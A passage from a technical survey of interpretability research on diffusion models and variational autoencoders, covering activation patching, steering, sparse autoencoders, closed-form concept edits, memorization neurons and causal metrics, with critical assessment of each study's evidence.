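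To locate Batman, for example, the researchers generated images from prompts such as "the Batman walking through a desert". They averaged the contribution of the tokens for "the Batman" over positions, prompts and seeds, and selected the blocks with the highest averages. This selection is only observational. To intervene, they gave the selected blocks the prompt "a character walking through a desert" and checked whether Batman disappeared. In FLUX, they did this by running the model on both prompts and copying the text vectors that enter the selected blocks from one run to the other.

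The experiments covered three transformer models and tested artists' styles, celebrities, copyrighted characters, landmarks, animals, and violent or sexual content. The selected blocks were concentrated in a narrow part of the network in SANA but were more spread out in PixArt-α. In FLUX, switching a given number of blocks to the neutral prompt removed characters, landmarks and celebrities more often than animals. In PixArt-α, switching four of the 28 blocks removed the styles of about 80% of the artists, but Picasso's style took six to eight blocks and Van Gogh's about twelve.

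The researchers also compared their ranking with a direct search through all 28 runs of six adjacent blocks in PixArt-α (counting runs that wrap around from the last block to the first). Measured similarity to the artist's style fell by 0.081 with the best run and by 0.070 with the six top-ranked blocks. The ranking therefore achieved 86% of the effect with about a twenty-eighth of the computation. But the six top-ranked blocks did not have to be adjacent and still had less effect than the best adjacent six, so the blocks where a token contributes most are not exactly the blocks where removing it has the largest effect. One explanation is that later blocks can replace a large contribution in one block but not a smaller one elsewhere.

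### The same procedure in music

Text-to-music diffusion models also receive their prompts through cross-attention, so the key and value patch carries over with little change. Short stretches of time take the place of image positions. In *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering*, Staniszewski, Zaleska and colleagues (2026) applied the patch to AudioLDM2, which has a UNet, and to Stable Audio Open and Ace-Step, which are transformers.

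They took captions from a music dataset and swapped one attribute, for example "violin" for "trumpet" or a female voice for a male one. The attributes were the singer's gender, tempo, mood, six instruments and three genres. For each attribute, they used up to 256 pairs of prompts with eight seeds. They measured a layer's impact as a normalised effect like the one Zhang and Nanda recommend for language models. Instead of the logit difference, they used the similarity between the audio and a description of the target attribute, as scored by a separately trained model. The team states that the impact lies between 0 and 1, but a patch could push it outside that range by lowering the similarity or raising it above the value for the target prompt.

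They averaged each layer's impact over the attributes and kept those with an average of at least 0.10. This left seven of 64 cross-attention layers in AudioLDM2, three of 24 in Stable Audio Open and two of 24 in Ace-Step. The team calls these layers a "semantic bottleneck" that different musical attributes share. They contrast this with image generators, where different kinds of concepts are mostly located in different layers.

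Averaging over the twelve attributes favours this conclusion. A layer that completely controlled the sound of the flute but had no effect on the other eleven attributes would have an average impact of 1/12, or about 0.083, and would miss the threshold. The averages show that a few layers have a broad influence, but they do not rule out specialised layers elsewhere.

A second experiment gives better evidence for the bottleneck. It uses activation steering, which adds a vector to a layer's output during generation:

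h′ = h + α · v

Here v is the average difference between the layer's outputs with and without the attribute in the prompt, and α sets the strength. The researchers steered all the cross-attention layers, only the located ones, or all except the located ones. For the same amount of change to the original audio, steering only the located layers brought out the attribute most strongly. Steering only the other layers left the attribute close to its original level, and for female vocals it sometimes had the opposite effect. The other layers could not introduce the attribute by themselves, although this may be partly because the located layers still received the original prompt and counteracted the steering.

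Listeners also preferred the narrower intervention. When they compared Ace-Step outputs on whether the attribute had appeared without damage to the rest of the music, they favoured steering the located layers in 47% of comparisons and steering all layers in 15%. But the best place to intervene depends on the kind of intervention. Concept Sliders, a method that trains small changes to the weights, scored 21% to 25% lower on the team's overall measure of effectiveness when restricted to the same layers.

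### Attributes that the prompt leaves open

All the experiments so far swap one description for another, so they can only find layers that respond to a description. But prompts leave many features of a picture unspecified. For example, "a photo of a person" does not mention gender, so the starting noise determines how the person looks. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (April 2026) reports a search for the layers involved in determining such features.

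The researchers generated many images from an open prompt and used a classifier to label each one, for example as a man or a woman. For every layer and step of Stable Diffusion v1.5, they trained a linear probe, a classifier that predicts the label from a weighted sum of the layer's activations. Probes were more accurate on activations taken after self-attention than on those taken after cross-attention, and accuracy peaked near the middle of the UNet.

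A probe shows only that the information is present, which in a generator is to be expected. The researchers therefore used each probe's weights as a steering direction and tried to balance the genders, ages and races in the generated images. They measured the distance between the resulting proportions and the desired ones:

| | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
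| Steering after cross-attention | 0.365 | 0.612 | 0.428 |
| Steering after self-attention | 0.085 | 0.273 | 0.298 |

If the goal is an even split between two genders, a distance of 0.564 corresponds to a split of about 90 to 10. Steering after cross-attention would bring this to about 76 to 24, and steering after self-attention to about 56 to 44.

The researchers suggest that the noise contains independent hints in different places, such as a hairstyle in one and lipstick in another, and that self-attention makes them consistent. This fits with how self-attention exchanges information between image positions, and is compatible with the LocoGen results, which concern attributes that the prompt does name.

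In a test on SDXL, the researchers steered 100 images generated from the prompt "a photo of the USA president" towards Barack Obama. Steering the 20 self-attention layers with the most accurate probes succeeded in 83% of cases, compared with 51% for 20 random layers. Steering all 70 layers succeeded in 91% but changed the images much more. The probes therefore identify better layers to steer, but random layers also work about half the time, so the choice of president is not confined to a few layers.

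The researchers go further and argue that the model uses different mechanisms for choices it makes itself and choices the prompt dictates, because a probe can often distinguish pictures of men generated from "a photo of a person" from those generated from "a photo of a man". Accuracy ranged from 57% to 89% over eight such comparisons. But the two prompts contain different words, which would affect the activations even if the same layers determined the person's gender in both cases. Steering directions learned from prompts that specify gender also balanced the genders about as well as directions learned from prompts that leave it open, with distances of 0.087 and 0.089, which is hard to reconcile with two separate mechanisms.

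### Looking for circuits

A list of important layers does not show how they work together. A circuit is a set of connected components that carries out a particular task, including the connections themselves. Path patching can test a proposed circuit because it measures the effect of one component on another.

Roy (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Diffusion Models*, analyzes models that generate faces at the circuit level. Roy designed a UNet with 262 million parameters for the study and used 2,000 computer-drawn faces and 2,000 photographs of celebrities. Roy justifies the new design by incorrectly claiming that Stable Diffusion and most other diffusion models have no explicit self-attention to examine. Basu and colleagues had already traced 16 self-attention layers in Stable Diffusion.

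Roy names eight attention heads after functions such as edge detection, texture analysis and semantic understanding, based partly on their entropy. Entropy is 0 bits for a head that puts all its attention weight on one position and 6 bits for a head that spreads it evenly over 64. But low entropy shows only that a head attends to few positions, not whether it detects edges or something else there. Roy acknowledges that testing these functions directly would require removing individual heads, which the study did not do.

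The interventions removed whole groups of layers and measured how much the error of the model's predictions increased:

impact = (error after removal − original error) / original error

Removing the middle layers raised the error from 0.0246 to 0.0624, an impact of 1.54. Removing the last decoder layers had an impact of 1.22, compared with 0.24 for the first encoder layers. Roy attributes the large effect of the middle layers to a bottleneck through which all information must pass. However, the model's skip connections carry some information directly from the encoder to the decoder, bypassing the middle layers. Removing layers can also give later layers off-distribution inputs, and the error is measured over the whole image, so the experiment can't show whether the middle layers handle faces, edges or any other specific feature.

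The study's other main claim is that the model develops different algorithms for drawn and photographed faces. Roy measured the complexity of the activations with a formula based on their spread, range and sparsity. Over five training runs with different seeds, the ratio of complexity for photographs to complexity for drawings averaged 1.01 and ranged from 0.82 to 1.15, and Roy accepts that the difference is not robust. The reported effect sizes, each the difference between two averages divided by their standard deviation, also look too large. For complexity, the averages are 0.114 and 0.116, with spreads of about 0.0075. If those spreads are standard deviations, the effect size is roughly 0.27, but the study reports 0.80.

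The remaining result is a ranking of layer groups in one small model by how much damage removing each group causes. Establishing a circuit would require showing that a particular head passes particular information to another, as researchers did for the name-completion task in GPT-2.

### Features inside a layer

Patching a whole layer or its text input moves everything that it contains at once. Individual activations are not always a better unit, because one activation may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate them. It rewrites a layer's activation vector h as a sum

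h ≈ s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + … + s_n f_n

in which the vectors f, called features, are the same for all inputs, and nearly all the coefficients s are zero for any given input. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one thing that a person could name.

Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, trained sparse autoencoders on SDXL Turbo, a version of SDXL that can generate an image in one to four steps. They chose four of the 11 blocks through which the prompt enters the UNet. For 1.5 million prompts, they collected each block's update (its output minus its input) at all 256 positions of the grid. Their best autoencoders have 5,120 features per block and use at most 160 of them at any position.

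To switch a feature on or off, the researchers add a multiple of it to the block's update:

new update at position (i, j) = old update + A_ij · f

The map A sets a feature's strength at each position, so researchers can add the feature to one corner of the picture and leave the rest alone, much as Bau and colleagues did with the units of a GAN. The autoencoder's sum only approximates the real update, but this matters little here because the intervention keeps the original update, including whatever the autoencoder failed to capture, and changes only the chosen feature.

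The researchers found that, under guidance, a feature's effects inhibit each other if they add it to both the pass with the prompt and the pass without it. They therefore add it in the first and subtract it in the second. Suppose adding the feature shifts a prediction by δ and subtracting it shifts the prediction by −δ. With the guidance formula of Ho and Salimans, adding it to both passes shifts the guided prediction by δ, while adding it to one and subtracting it from the other shifts it by (1 + 2w)δ, which is 13 times as much when w = 6.

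To test the features, Surkov and colleagues moved them between two runs with the same noise and nearly identical prompts, such as "a cute little pig with big eyes" and the same phrase with "bunny". A segmentation model marked the animal in each picture. The researchers then subtracted some of the features inside the bunny's outline and added some from inside the pig's, which produced an animal with traits of both. Patching the whole update could not do this selectively, because the update at each position mixes information about the species with other information.

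They repeated this for nine kinds of edit and compared it with moving individual neurons and with moving the blocks' whole update inside the outline. They scored each result by its similarity to the original picture and its fit with the new prompt, and reported that features allowed the finest control. The features of one block were best for adding, removing or changing objects, and those of another for changing colour, background or style. The researchers selected the 296 examples by hand from 450, keeping those in which the model had drawn both prompts correctly and the segmentation had worked, so the comparison doesn't show how well the method does on the rest.

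The autoencoders, though trained only on one-step generation, also captured most of the variation in the updates when SDXL Turbo took four steps and when the original SDXL took 20. The active features changed quickly at first and then stayed much the same for most of the process. This stability makes them easier to track over time than a patch that needs new donor activations at every step.

In music, the advantage of features over whole-layer steering is less clear. Staniszewski and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the located layers of Ace-Step and steered with the features most closely tied to each attribute. This scored 0.118 on their combined measure of how strongly the attribute appears and how well the original audio is preserved. Adding the plain average difference in the same layers scored 0.104, and the reported uncertainty was 0.019 for both. Listeners rated the plain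 difference slightly higher for how seamlessly the attribute had been added, at 3.32 out of 5 against 3.22.

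## Editing the model as a test of localization, 2023 to 2026

A patch affects only one run of the model, whereas an edit to the weights affects every later run, so researchers use edits to check the results of patching. If a layer handles Van Gogh's style, changing its weights should remove that style from every picture and leave other pictures unchanged. The same edit should also fail at a different layer, because otherwise its success would not show where the model handles the style.

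### Editing the text encoder

Causal tracing of Stable Diffusion had pointed to the first self-attention layer of the text encoder. DiffQuickFix, the editing method that Basu and colleagues built on this result, changes one matrix in that layer, W, which turns the result of attention into the layer's output. The user supplies pairs of captions, such as one that names Van Gogh and one that asks only for a painting. For pair i, let k_i be the vector that W receives at the last token of the name, and let v_i be the output that the original matrix W′ gives for the replacement caption. The new matrix minimises

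Σ ‖W k_i − v_i‖² + λ ‖W − W′‖²

The first term makes the name produce the replacement's output, and the second keeps the matrix close to the original. Because the problem contains no non-linear step, it has an exact solution:

W = (λW′ + Σ v_i k_iᵀ)(λI + Σ k_i k_iᵀ)⁻¹

The edit requires no training images and takes less than a second. Basu and colleagues report that it is 1,000 times faster than methods that fine-tune the UNet.

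The formula also shows when an edit will affect other concepts. With a single pair, the layer's output for any other input x shifts by

(v − W′k) · (k·x) / (λ + ‖k‖²)

Suppose k has length 1 and λ is 0.25. The edited name then moves 1/1.25, or 80%, of the way to its replacement. A second name whose vector has length 1 and a cosine of 0.5 with k shifts half as much in the same direction. A name whose vector is at right angles to k does not shift. A closed-form edit is therefore specific only if the encoder already represents the concepts with sufficiently different vectors.

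The side effects seem to have been small. When Basu and colleagues removed one concept and tested the model on others, such as Monet's style after removing Van Gogh's, the CLIP-Scores hardly changed. Removing 50 artists' styles at once lowered the average CLIP-Score between the pictures and the artists' names from 0.29 to 0.21. When they updated outdated facts, such as who is president of the United States, the score for the old answer fell from 0.28 to 0.23 and the score for the new one rose from 0.22 to 0.29.

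The best evidence for localization is that the same edit failed in other layers. When Basu and colleagues applied it to each of the encoder's other 11 self-attention layers, the concepts still appeared in the pictures. But the edit is fitted only to the last token of the name, and by the later layers other tokens also carry information about the name. Edits to those layers may therefore have failed because they missed this information, even if the layers also help to process the name.

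The edits failed on some prompts. After Basu and colleagues removed Van Gogh's style, "Starry Night painting" still produced it. After they replaced the Eiffel Tower with the Taj Mahal, prompts about the scenery of Paris still produced the Eiffel Tower. They accept that the concepts remain in the UNet. DiffQuickFix changes how the encoder processes a name, and its success is good evidence that the first layer is involved in that processing, but not that the layer stores what a Van Gogh looks like.

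### Editing cross-attention

LocoEdit is the second closed-form method, which Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, applied to the cross-attention layers that LocoGen had selected. It changes the matrices that turn the text embedding into keys and values. For each of them, with Ŵ as the original matrix, it minimises

‖X_orig W − X_target Ŵ‖² + λ ‖W − Ŵ‖²

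The rows of X_orig are text vectors from prompts that name the concept, and the rows of X_target come from the same prompts without it. As in DiffQuickFix, each prompt contributes only the vector for the subject's last token.

Success varied between models. The CLIP-Score for an artist's style fell most in Stable Diffusion v1-5 and OpenJourney, a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion, and less in v2-1 and SD-XL. Edits to facts worked about equally well in all four. DeepFloyd produced pictures that made no sense after it was edited.

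To check for side effects, the team used 320 everyday prompts that named an object and a place. The unedited Stable Diffusion v1-5 had an average CLIP-Score of 30.04 (scaled by 100).

| Method | After removing a style | After removing an object |
|---|---|---|
| DiffQuickFix | 29.61 | 29.32 |
| LocoEdit | 29.99 | 29.40 |

By this measure, both methods barely change the model's output on ordinary prompts, and LocoEdit's style edits change it least. On the edited concepts, LocoEdit did about as well as earlier methods for style, better than DiffQuickFix for facts and slightly worse for objects.

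LocoEdit is hardly an independent test of LocoGen. It changes a layer's matrices so that the original text produces the same keys and values that the replacement text produced under LocoGen. If the fit were perfect for every token, the edited layer would compute exactly what it computed during LocoGen's intervention. The edit should therefore remove a style at any layer where the intervention did, whatever the reason the intervention worked. It can still show that the change carries over to new prompts and does little harm elsewhere.

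It matters, then, how well the intervention worked. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues report that human evaluators confirmed its effect in 92.58% of cases. The evaluators rated the change in an attribute from 1 (none) to 5 (complete), and this figure counts every rating above 1. The full ratings show large differences between attributes:

| Rating | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 90% | 92% | 100% |
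| 3 or more | 64% | 81% | 96% |
| 4 or more | 38% | 62% | 87% |
| 5 | 14% | 39% | 59% |

The intervention usually replaced one president or monarch with another. It usually weakened an artist's style but rarely removed it completely, so layers other than the located ones probably also contribute to the style.

The team also compared editing the located layers with editing all the cross-attention layers. In example images of objects and facts, editing all the layers sometimes gave the wrong result, which is a practical reason to edit fewer. A test of localization would instead compare editing the located block with editing other blocks of the same size.

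### Counter-evidence from language models

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, carried out that kind of comparison on language models. They took 652 facts that the model GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact, they used causal tracing to measure how much the MLPs around each layer restored the right answer. They then edited one layer at a time with ROME, the method that Meng and colleagues had designed on the basis of causal tracing, to make the model give a chosen false answer. Their score for an edit was

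(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new answer. If tracing shows where to edit, a fact with a large tracing effect at layer 6 should be easier to change there than a fact with a small one.

Hase and colleagues found a correlation of −0.13 between tracing effect and edit success at layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. When they predicted edit success across nine layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

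Those last figures exaggerate the point somewhat. ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the final one, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but the tracing effect never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It added the most when the task was to make the model answer correctly despite a noised subject, which is almost the same setup as causal tracing itself.

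Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that other layers supply. Suppose that the strength of a style is the sum of two layers' outputs, and that the first layer contributes 5 and the second contributes 0. Patching would correctly find that only the first layer matters. An editor could still remove the style by changing the second layer's output to −5, and the patching result would remain correct. They conclude that tracing shows where the model carries information in an ordinary run, while editing shows where one can intervene to change the answer.

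Hase and colleagues' findings on language models do not transfer directly to image models. In GPT-J, every layer adds to a running total that later layers read, so an edit in one layer can easily override what other layers add. In Stable Diffusion, when one cross-attention layer is edited, others still supply "Van Gogh" directly from the prompt, so the choice of layer may matter more. It did matter in the text encoder, where editing succeeded in only one of the 12 self-attention layers. Hase and colleagues tested only two language models on short factual prompts, and they warn against applying their conclusions to other settings.

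Meng and colleagues compared averages over many facts, and the mismatch between tracing and editing appeared only when Hase and colleagues looked at one fact at a time. The evidence on images lacks this kind of case-by-case comparison. In Stable Diffusion's text encoder, tracing led to the same layer for every kind of attribute, so the encoder cannot be used to test whether concepts with different locations need different edits. DeepFloyd would be a better test case, because LocoGen traced Van Gogh's style to a block starting at layer 12 and Monet's to one starting at layer 16, but LocoEdit does not work in that model.

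### Memorized training images

Text-to-image models sometimes reproduce training images. If a few neurons are responsible, a publisher could switch them off before releasing the model. *Finding NeMo* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2024) looked for such neurons in Stable Diffusion v1.4, using 500 prompts known to cause replication. It distinguishes verbatim memorization, where every seed gives the training image, from template memorization, where the composition is fixed but some details vary.

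Generating full images for every combination of neurons would take too long, so they looked for signs of memorization in the first denoising step. Starting from noise x_T with prompt y, they computed

δ = ε(x_T, T, y) − x_T

the difference between the predicted noise and the actual noise. For a memorized prompt, δ looks similar whatever the seed, because the model is already heading for the same picture. They compared δ across ten seeds and took the highest pairwise similarity as the memorization score. A prompt counted as memorized if it scored above 0.428, which is one standard deviation above the average for 50,000 ordinary prompts.

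The search covers the value layers of cross-attention in the UNet's down-blocks and mid-block, where a neuron is one coordinate of the value vectors. It has two stages:

1. Find the neurons whose activation on the memorized prompt is at least five standard deviations from their usual level, and set them to zero. If the memorization score is still too high, lower this limit step by step and add each layer's most active neurons, until the score falls below the threshold.
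2. Switch the neurons back on, first a layer at a time and then one by one. If the score stays below the threshold, leave them on. The neurons that have to stay off are the memorization neurons.

Hintersdorf and colleagues then generated images with new seeds and measured similarity with a network trained to detect copies:

| | Verbatim | Template |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of neurons found | 4 | 21 |
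| Similarity to the training image, before | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| Similarity to the training image, after | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Similarity to the unedited model's image, after | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| The same, with random neurons switched off | 0.999 | 0.997 |

For template prompts, similarity to the training image is uninformative because it was already low before the edit, but the last two rows show that the edit changed these pictures too. Switching off random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. Image quality on ordinary prompts hardly changed, even with 750 neurons switched off.

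The search returned a single neuron for 28 of the verbatim prompts, and five or fewer for two-thirds of the verbatim prompts. About a third of the template prompts involved 50 neurons or more. Hintersdorf and colleagues conclude that verbatim memorization can often be located precisely.

The number of neurons found depends partly on how the search works. Suppose that replication requires three neurons, A, B and C, to be active together. The second stage starts with all three off and switches them back on one at a time. The picture does not return when A and then B are switched on, so both stay on. It returns when C is switched on, so the search identifies C as the one responsible neuron. In the reverse order, it would have identified A. A short list therefore shows that switching off a few neurons is enough to prevent replication, but other neurons may be equally necessary for it.

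The study also contains evidence that the neurons do not store the pictures. One neuron in the first value layer was involved in replicating several pictures of people, and another in replicating several podcast covers. Together they accounted for 17% of the verbatim prompts. A neuron shared by several pictures can't store the details that distinguish them. Hintersdorf and colleagues say that these neurons trigger the replication and that other parts of the UNet carry it out, although elsewhere they describe locating where the model memorizes individual images.

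*Finding Dori* (2025) disputes the claim that memorization is local. It argues that switching off the neurons stops the known caption from producing a picture, but a different input can still make the model reproduce it. If a picture returns while the neurons are off, the rest of the network must still contain enough information to draw it. This contradicts the claim that a few neurons store the picture, but not the narrower claim that they trigger it for a particular caption. The search in *Finding NeMo* starts from one caption per picture, so it could only establish the narrower claim. The difference is important to someone who wants to publish a model without private images in it, because blocking a caption does not remove the image.

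### Why whole-layer patches damage the picture

An edit can also fail to be specific because it replaces too much. *ActErase* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) removes concepts from Stable Diffusion v1.5 by patching activations in every feed-forward layer throughout generation, without changing any weights. The method collects activations from prompts with and without the concept, then inserts the concept-free ones whenever someone uses the model. Replacing each layer's activations completely removed the concept, but also much of the rest of the picture. Copying a whole layer also brings in unrelated content from the concept-free runs.

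Their solution is a mask. They give every activation an importance score, computed from the activation and the layer's weights, once for the concept-free prompt (I_s) and once for the prompt with the concept (I_t). The mask selects the activations where

I_s ≥ τ and I_s < I_t

so an activation has to be more important with the concept than without it. The patched layer is then

x_patched = M · x_avg + (1 − M) · x_t

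where M is 1 for the selected activations and 0 elsewhere, x_avg is the average concept-free activation, and x_t is the recipient's own activation. Sun and colleagues tested the effect of the mask while removing nudity, and measured quality on 30,000 ordinary captions. For the Fréchet Inception Distance, lower is better.

| Version | Fréchet Inception Distance | CLIP-Score |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 17.00 | 31.38 |
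| Patch without a mask | 84.57 | 25.75 |
| Mask with τ = 0.01 | 16.65 | 30.42 |
| Mask with τ = 0.02 | 36.73 | 28.98 |
| Mask with τ = 0.03 | 55.09 | 27.61 |

With τ = 0.01, the number of exposed body parts that a detector found in the images for 4,703 risky prompts fell from 665 to 6, while general quality stayed close to that of the original model. The unmasked patch removed the concept slightly more reliably, at a much higher cost. (By the formula, a higher τ should select fewer activations, but Sun and colleagues say that it selects more. The results fit this if τ is the share of activations selected.)

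Good general image quality can hide damage to particular concepts. When the masked patch removed one kind of object, such as churches or garbage trucks, a classifier still recognised that object in 0.2% to 4.2% of pictures of it, but recognised other objects in only 78% to 85% of theirs. TRCE, a method that uses training, preserved other objects in 92% to 97% of pictures, though it failed to remove churches. The mask makes the patch much more selective, but some of the activations the mask selects evidently help to draw other things.

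Sun and colleagues also tried the same settings on cross-attention, where 206 exposed body parts remained, compared with 6 for the feed-forward layers. This suggests that the feed-forward layers are a better place for this intervention. It does not show that they store the concept, because they process features that cross-attention has already introduced, and a different mask might suit cross-attention better. The method also patches all the feed-forward layers together, so the result does not locate the concept within the network.

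### How much an edit can prove

A successful edit shows that changing one location is enough to alter the output for the prompts tested. That location might produce the concept, pass on the word for it, or only be able to cancel what other layers produce. Making the same kind of edit at other locations helps rule out the last possibility. Distinguishing the first two requires a prompt that evokes the concept without naming it, such as "Starry Night painting" for Van Gogh's style. If the style returns, the edited layer was handling the name, and the knowledge of how to paint in that style is at least partly elsewhere.

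A failed edit is weaker evidence, because the fault may lie with the editing method. In DeepFloyd, giving a few layers a different prompt changed the picture as intended, so those layers do influence the attribute. Editing their matrices with LocoEdit failed, probably because LocoEdit changes the response to only one token, while DeepFloyd's text encoder spreads information about the subject over many. A failure counts against localization only if the experimenter has checked that the edited layer gives the intended output and the concept still appears.

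## Four levels of intervention in a variational autoencoder, 2025 to 2026

An experimenter can intervene in more places in a variational autoencoder than in a GAN, because a variational autoencoder has an encoder as well as a decoder. The framework of Roy and colleagues covers both. They compared three kinds of variational autoencoder on two datasets in the first version, from May 2025, and six kinds on five datasets in a later version.

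### Four interventions on one image

For example, a model with ten latent variables might receive an image of a heart near the left edge, from the dataset of small binary shapes that Higgins and colleagues used.

The experimenter first changes the input. The altered image x̃ shows the same heart near the right edge, with its size and rotation unchanged. The encoder E processes both images, and the response is

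Δz = E(x̃) − E(x)

If the third latent variable goes from −1.2 to 1.1 and the other nine hardly change, the encoder represents horizontal position mainly in the third variable, at least for this heart. The comparison isolates horizontal position because the dataset contains every combination of factors. A collection of celebrity photographs has no second picture of the same person that differs only in the beard, so changing one factor there usually changes others too.

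The latent sweep tests the decoder D. It is a latent traversal from −3 to 3, here of the third variable, except that the experimenter also subtracts the original reconstruction:

Δx = D(z̃) − D(z)

where z̃ is the code with the third variable changed. The row of pictures becomes a set of differences that one can average over many images.

To patch a neuron, the experimenter copies its activation from the run on the right-hand heart (the donor) into the run on the left-hand heart (the recipient), then runs the later layers. If the reconstructed heart shifts to the right, the neuron passes on information about position. Roy and colleagues list the lack of a summary score for patching as a limitation.

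For mediation analysis, the experimenter picks a component C, such as one channel of a layer. Moving the heart changed the third latent variable by 2.3, which is the total effect. The experimenter now runs the original image, gives only C its activation from the altered image, and records the change again. If the third variable moves by 0.46, then

mediation ratio = mediated effect / total effect = 0.46 / 2.3 = 0.2

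The mediated effect is Pearl's natural indirect effect. In 2026 the same team computed the ratio the other way round. They ran the altered image, froze C at its original activation, and subtracted the effect that remained:

mediation ratio = (total effect − remaining effect) / total effect

The two ratios differ when C interacts with other components. In the earlier example with Y = 2A + B + 3AB, restoring A alone gives 2/6, or 0.33, while freezing A gives (6 − 1)/6, or 0.83. The second ratio is larger because it includes the whole interaction in A's effect.

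### Three metrics

Causal Effect Strength (CES) measures how much the decoder's output changes when one latent variable i changes:

CES(i) = E[ ‖D(z) − D(z̃_i)‖² ]

CES is averaged over images and is higher for variables that change many pixels by a large amount. If the heart covers 200 pixels, moving it to an empty part of the picture changes 400 pixels, while turning it by a few degrees may change only 30 along its edge. A variable for position will therefore score higher than one for rotation, even if the decoder handles both equally well. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that moving a large object and shifting the colours slightly across the whole picture can give similar scores.

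Intervention specificity measures how concentrated the change is:

S(i) = 1 / (H(p_i) + ε)

Each share p_i is a pixel's squared change divided by the total, so the shares sum to 1. H is the entropy of these shares, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With natural logarithms, a change spread evenly over 100 pixels has an entropy of 4.6 and a specificity of 0.22, while one spread evenly over all 4,096 pixels has an entropy of 8.3 and a specificity of 0.12. A smaller affected area raises the score, whether or not the variable controls a single factor. A variable that changes only the colour of a wall could therefore score lower than one that mixes the shape and rotation of a small object, because the wall covers more pixels. The size of the change doesn't affect the score either, so a barely visible change to one pixel gets the highest possible specificity.

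Circuit modularity concerns a layer. The experimenter changes K factors in the input, one at a time, and records for each factor the list of changes Δa in the layer's neurons. With ρ as the correlation between two such lists,

M = 1 − average of |ρ(Δa_i, Δa_j)| over all pairs of factors

Roy and colleagues read a high M as a sign that different factors use largely separate sets of neurons, but correlation is a poor measure of this separation. Suppose a layer has four neurons, moving the heart changes them by (1, 1, 0, 0), and enlarging it changes them by (0, 0, 1, 1). The two sets are completely separate, but the correlation is −1, so M is 0. If enlarging the heart instead changes the neurons by (1, 0, 1, 0), the sets share a neuron, but the correlation is 0, so M is 1.

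The distortion is smaller in a wide layer where each factor affects few neurons, but it matters in a layer of ten latent variables. If five factors each changed a separate pair of variables by the same amount, every correlation would be −2/8 and M would be 0.75. M is highest when the factors' patterns of change are uncorrelated, whether or not the factors affect the same neurons.

To justify having several levels, Roy and colleagues removed one kind of intervention at a time. CES and specificity fell to zero without the latent sweep, modularity without the input changes, and the mediation score without mediation analysis. They conclude that each level provides unique information. But these results follow from the definitions, since nobody can compute the effect of changing a latent variable without changing one. A better test would be whether one score predicts another across many models.

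### Calibrating the sweep

A sweep from −3 to 3 suits a latent variable whose values have a standard deviation of 1, like the prior. If the standard deviation is only 0.1, the ends of the sweep lie 30 standard deviations from the variable's mean, but the decoder's output for these off-distribution values still counts towards CES.

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*, raised this problem when they extended the framework from images to tables of data. (They give the distance as 300 standard deviations for a variance of 0.01, but that variance means a standard deviation of 0.1, so it should be 30.) Their calibrated version is

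CES_cal(d) = E[ average over v of (1/n) · ‖D(z̃_d,v) − D(μ)‖₁ ]

v = μ_d + σ_eff · t, with t at 51 evenly spaced points from −3 to 3

Here μ is the encoder's mean code for the input, and z̃_d,v is that code with variable d set to v. The double bars with the subscript 1 stand for the sum of the absolute changes, and n is the number of outputs, such as pixels or table columns. The effective spread σ_eff is the larger of the standard deviation of the variable's means across the dataset and its typical posterior standard deviation for a single input. Using the larger value keeps the sweep from being too short when a variable's means lie close together but its value for any one input is very uncertain.

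The size of the correction is easy to work out for a decoder whose output changes in proportion to the variable. Suppose that each unit of change in the variable alters the average output by 0.02. Over a sweep from −3 to 3, the average distance from the centre is 1.5, so the uncalibrated score is 0.03. With an effective spread of 0.1, the calibrated sweep runs only from −0.3 to 0.3. The average distance is then 0.15 and the score is 0.003. In general,

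CES_cal / CES_fixed ≈ σ_eff

so at an effective spread of 0.1 the fixed sweep overestimates the variable's influence about tenfold. This calculation uses absolute changes for both scores. The CES of 2025 squares the changes, which would make the overestimate about a hundredfold. A real decoder may deviate from either figure, because its output can level off or behave erratically far from the usual values.

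Roy and colleagues say that an effective spread of 0.1 is common when the KL term has a large weight. The formula for the KL term gives reason to doubt this. Suppose that a variable's means average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.1 across the dataset, and that its posterior standard deviation is also 0.1. Its KL term then averages

½(0.01 + 0.01 − 1 − ln 0.01) ≈ 1.81

If the encoder multiplies both the means and the standard deviations by 7, and the decoder divides the variable by 7 before using it, the reconstructions stay exactly the same but the KL term falls to 0.35. Training can make this improvement, and a larger weight on the KL term increases the benefit. The term is lowest when the average of μ² and the average of σ² add up to 1. At least one of these averages must then be ½ or more, which means an effective spread of about 0.7 or more if σ is similar for all inputs. At 0.7,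 the fixed sweep overestimates the absolute effect by a factor of only 1.4.

A variable that a strong KL term has suppressed should also need little correction. Its posterior matches the prior, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so its effective spread is 1 and the two sweeps have the same width. Calibration is a sensible precaution, especially for models that have not finished training, but tenfold errors are probably rare in well-trained ones.

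The calibrated sweep can still go off-distribution. Read literally, the formula centres the sweep on the input's own mean, so an image with μ_d = 2 and an effective spread of 1 would get a sweep from −1 to 5, which extends further out than the old sweep. The calibrated sweep still moves one variable at a time, so it can produce combinations of values that no image has, such as a cosine and a sine that don't correspond to any angle.

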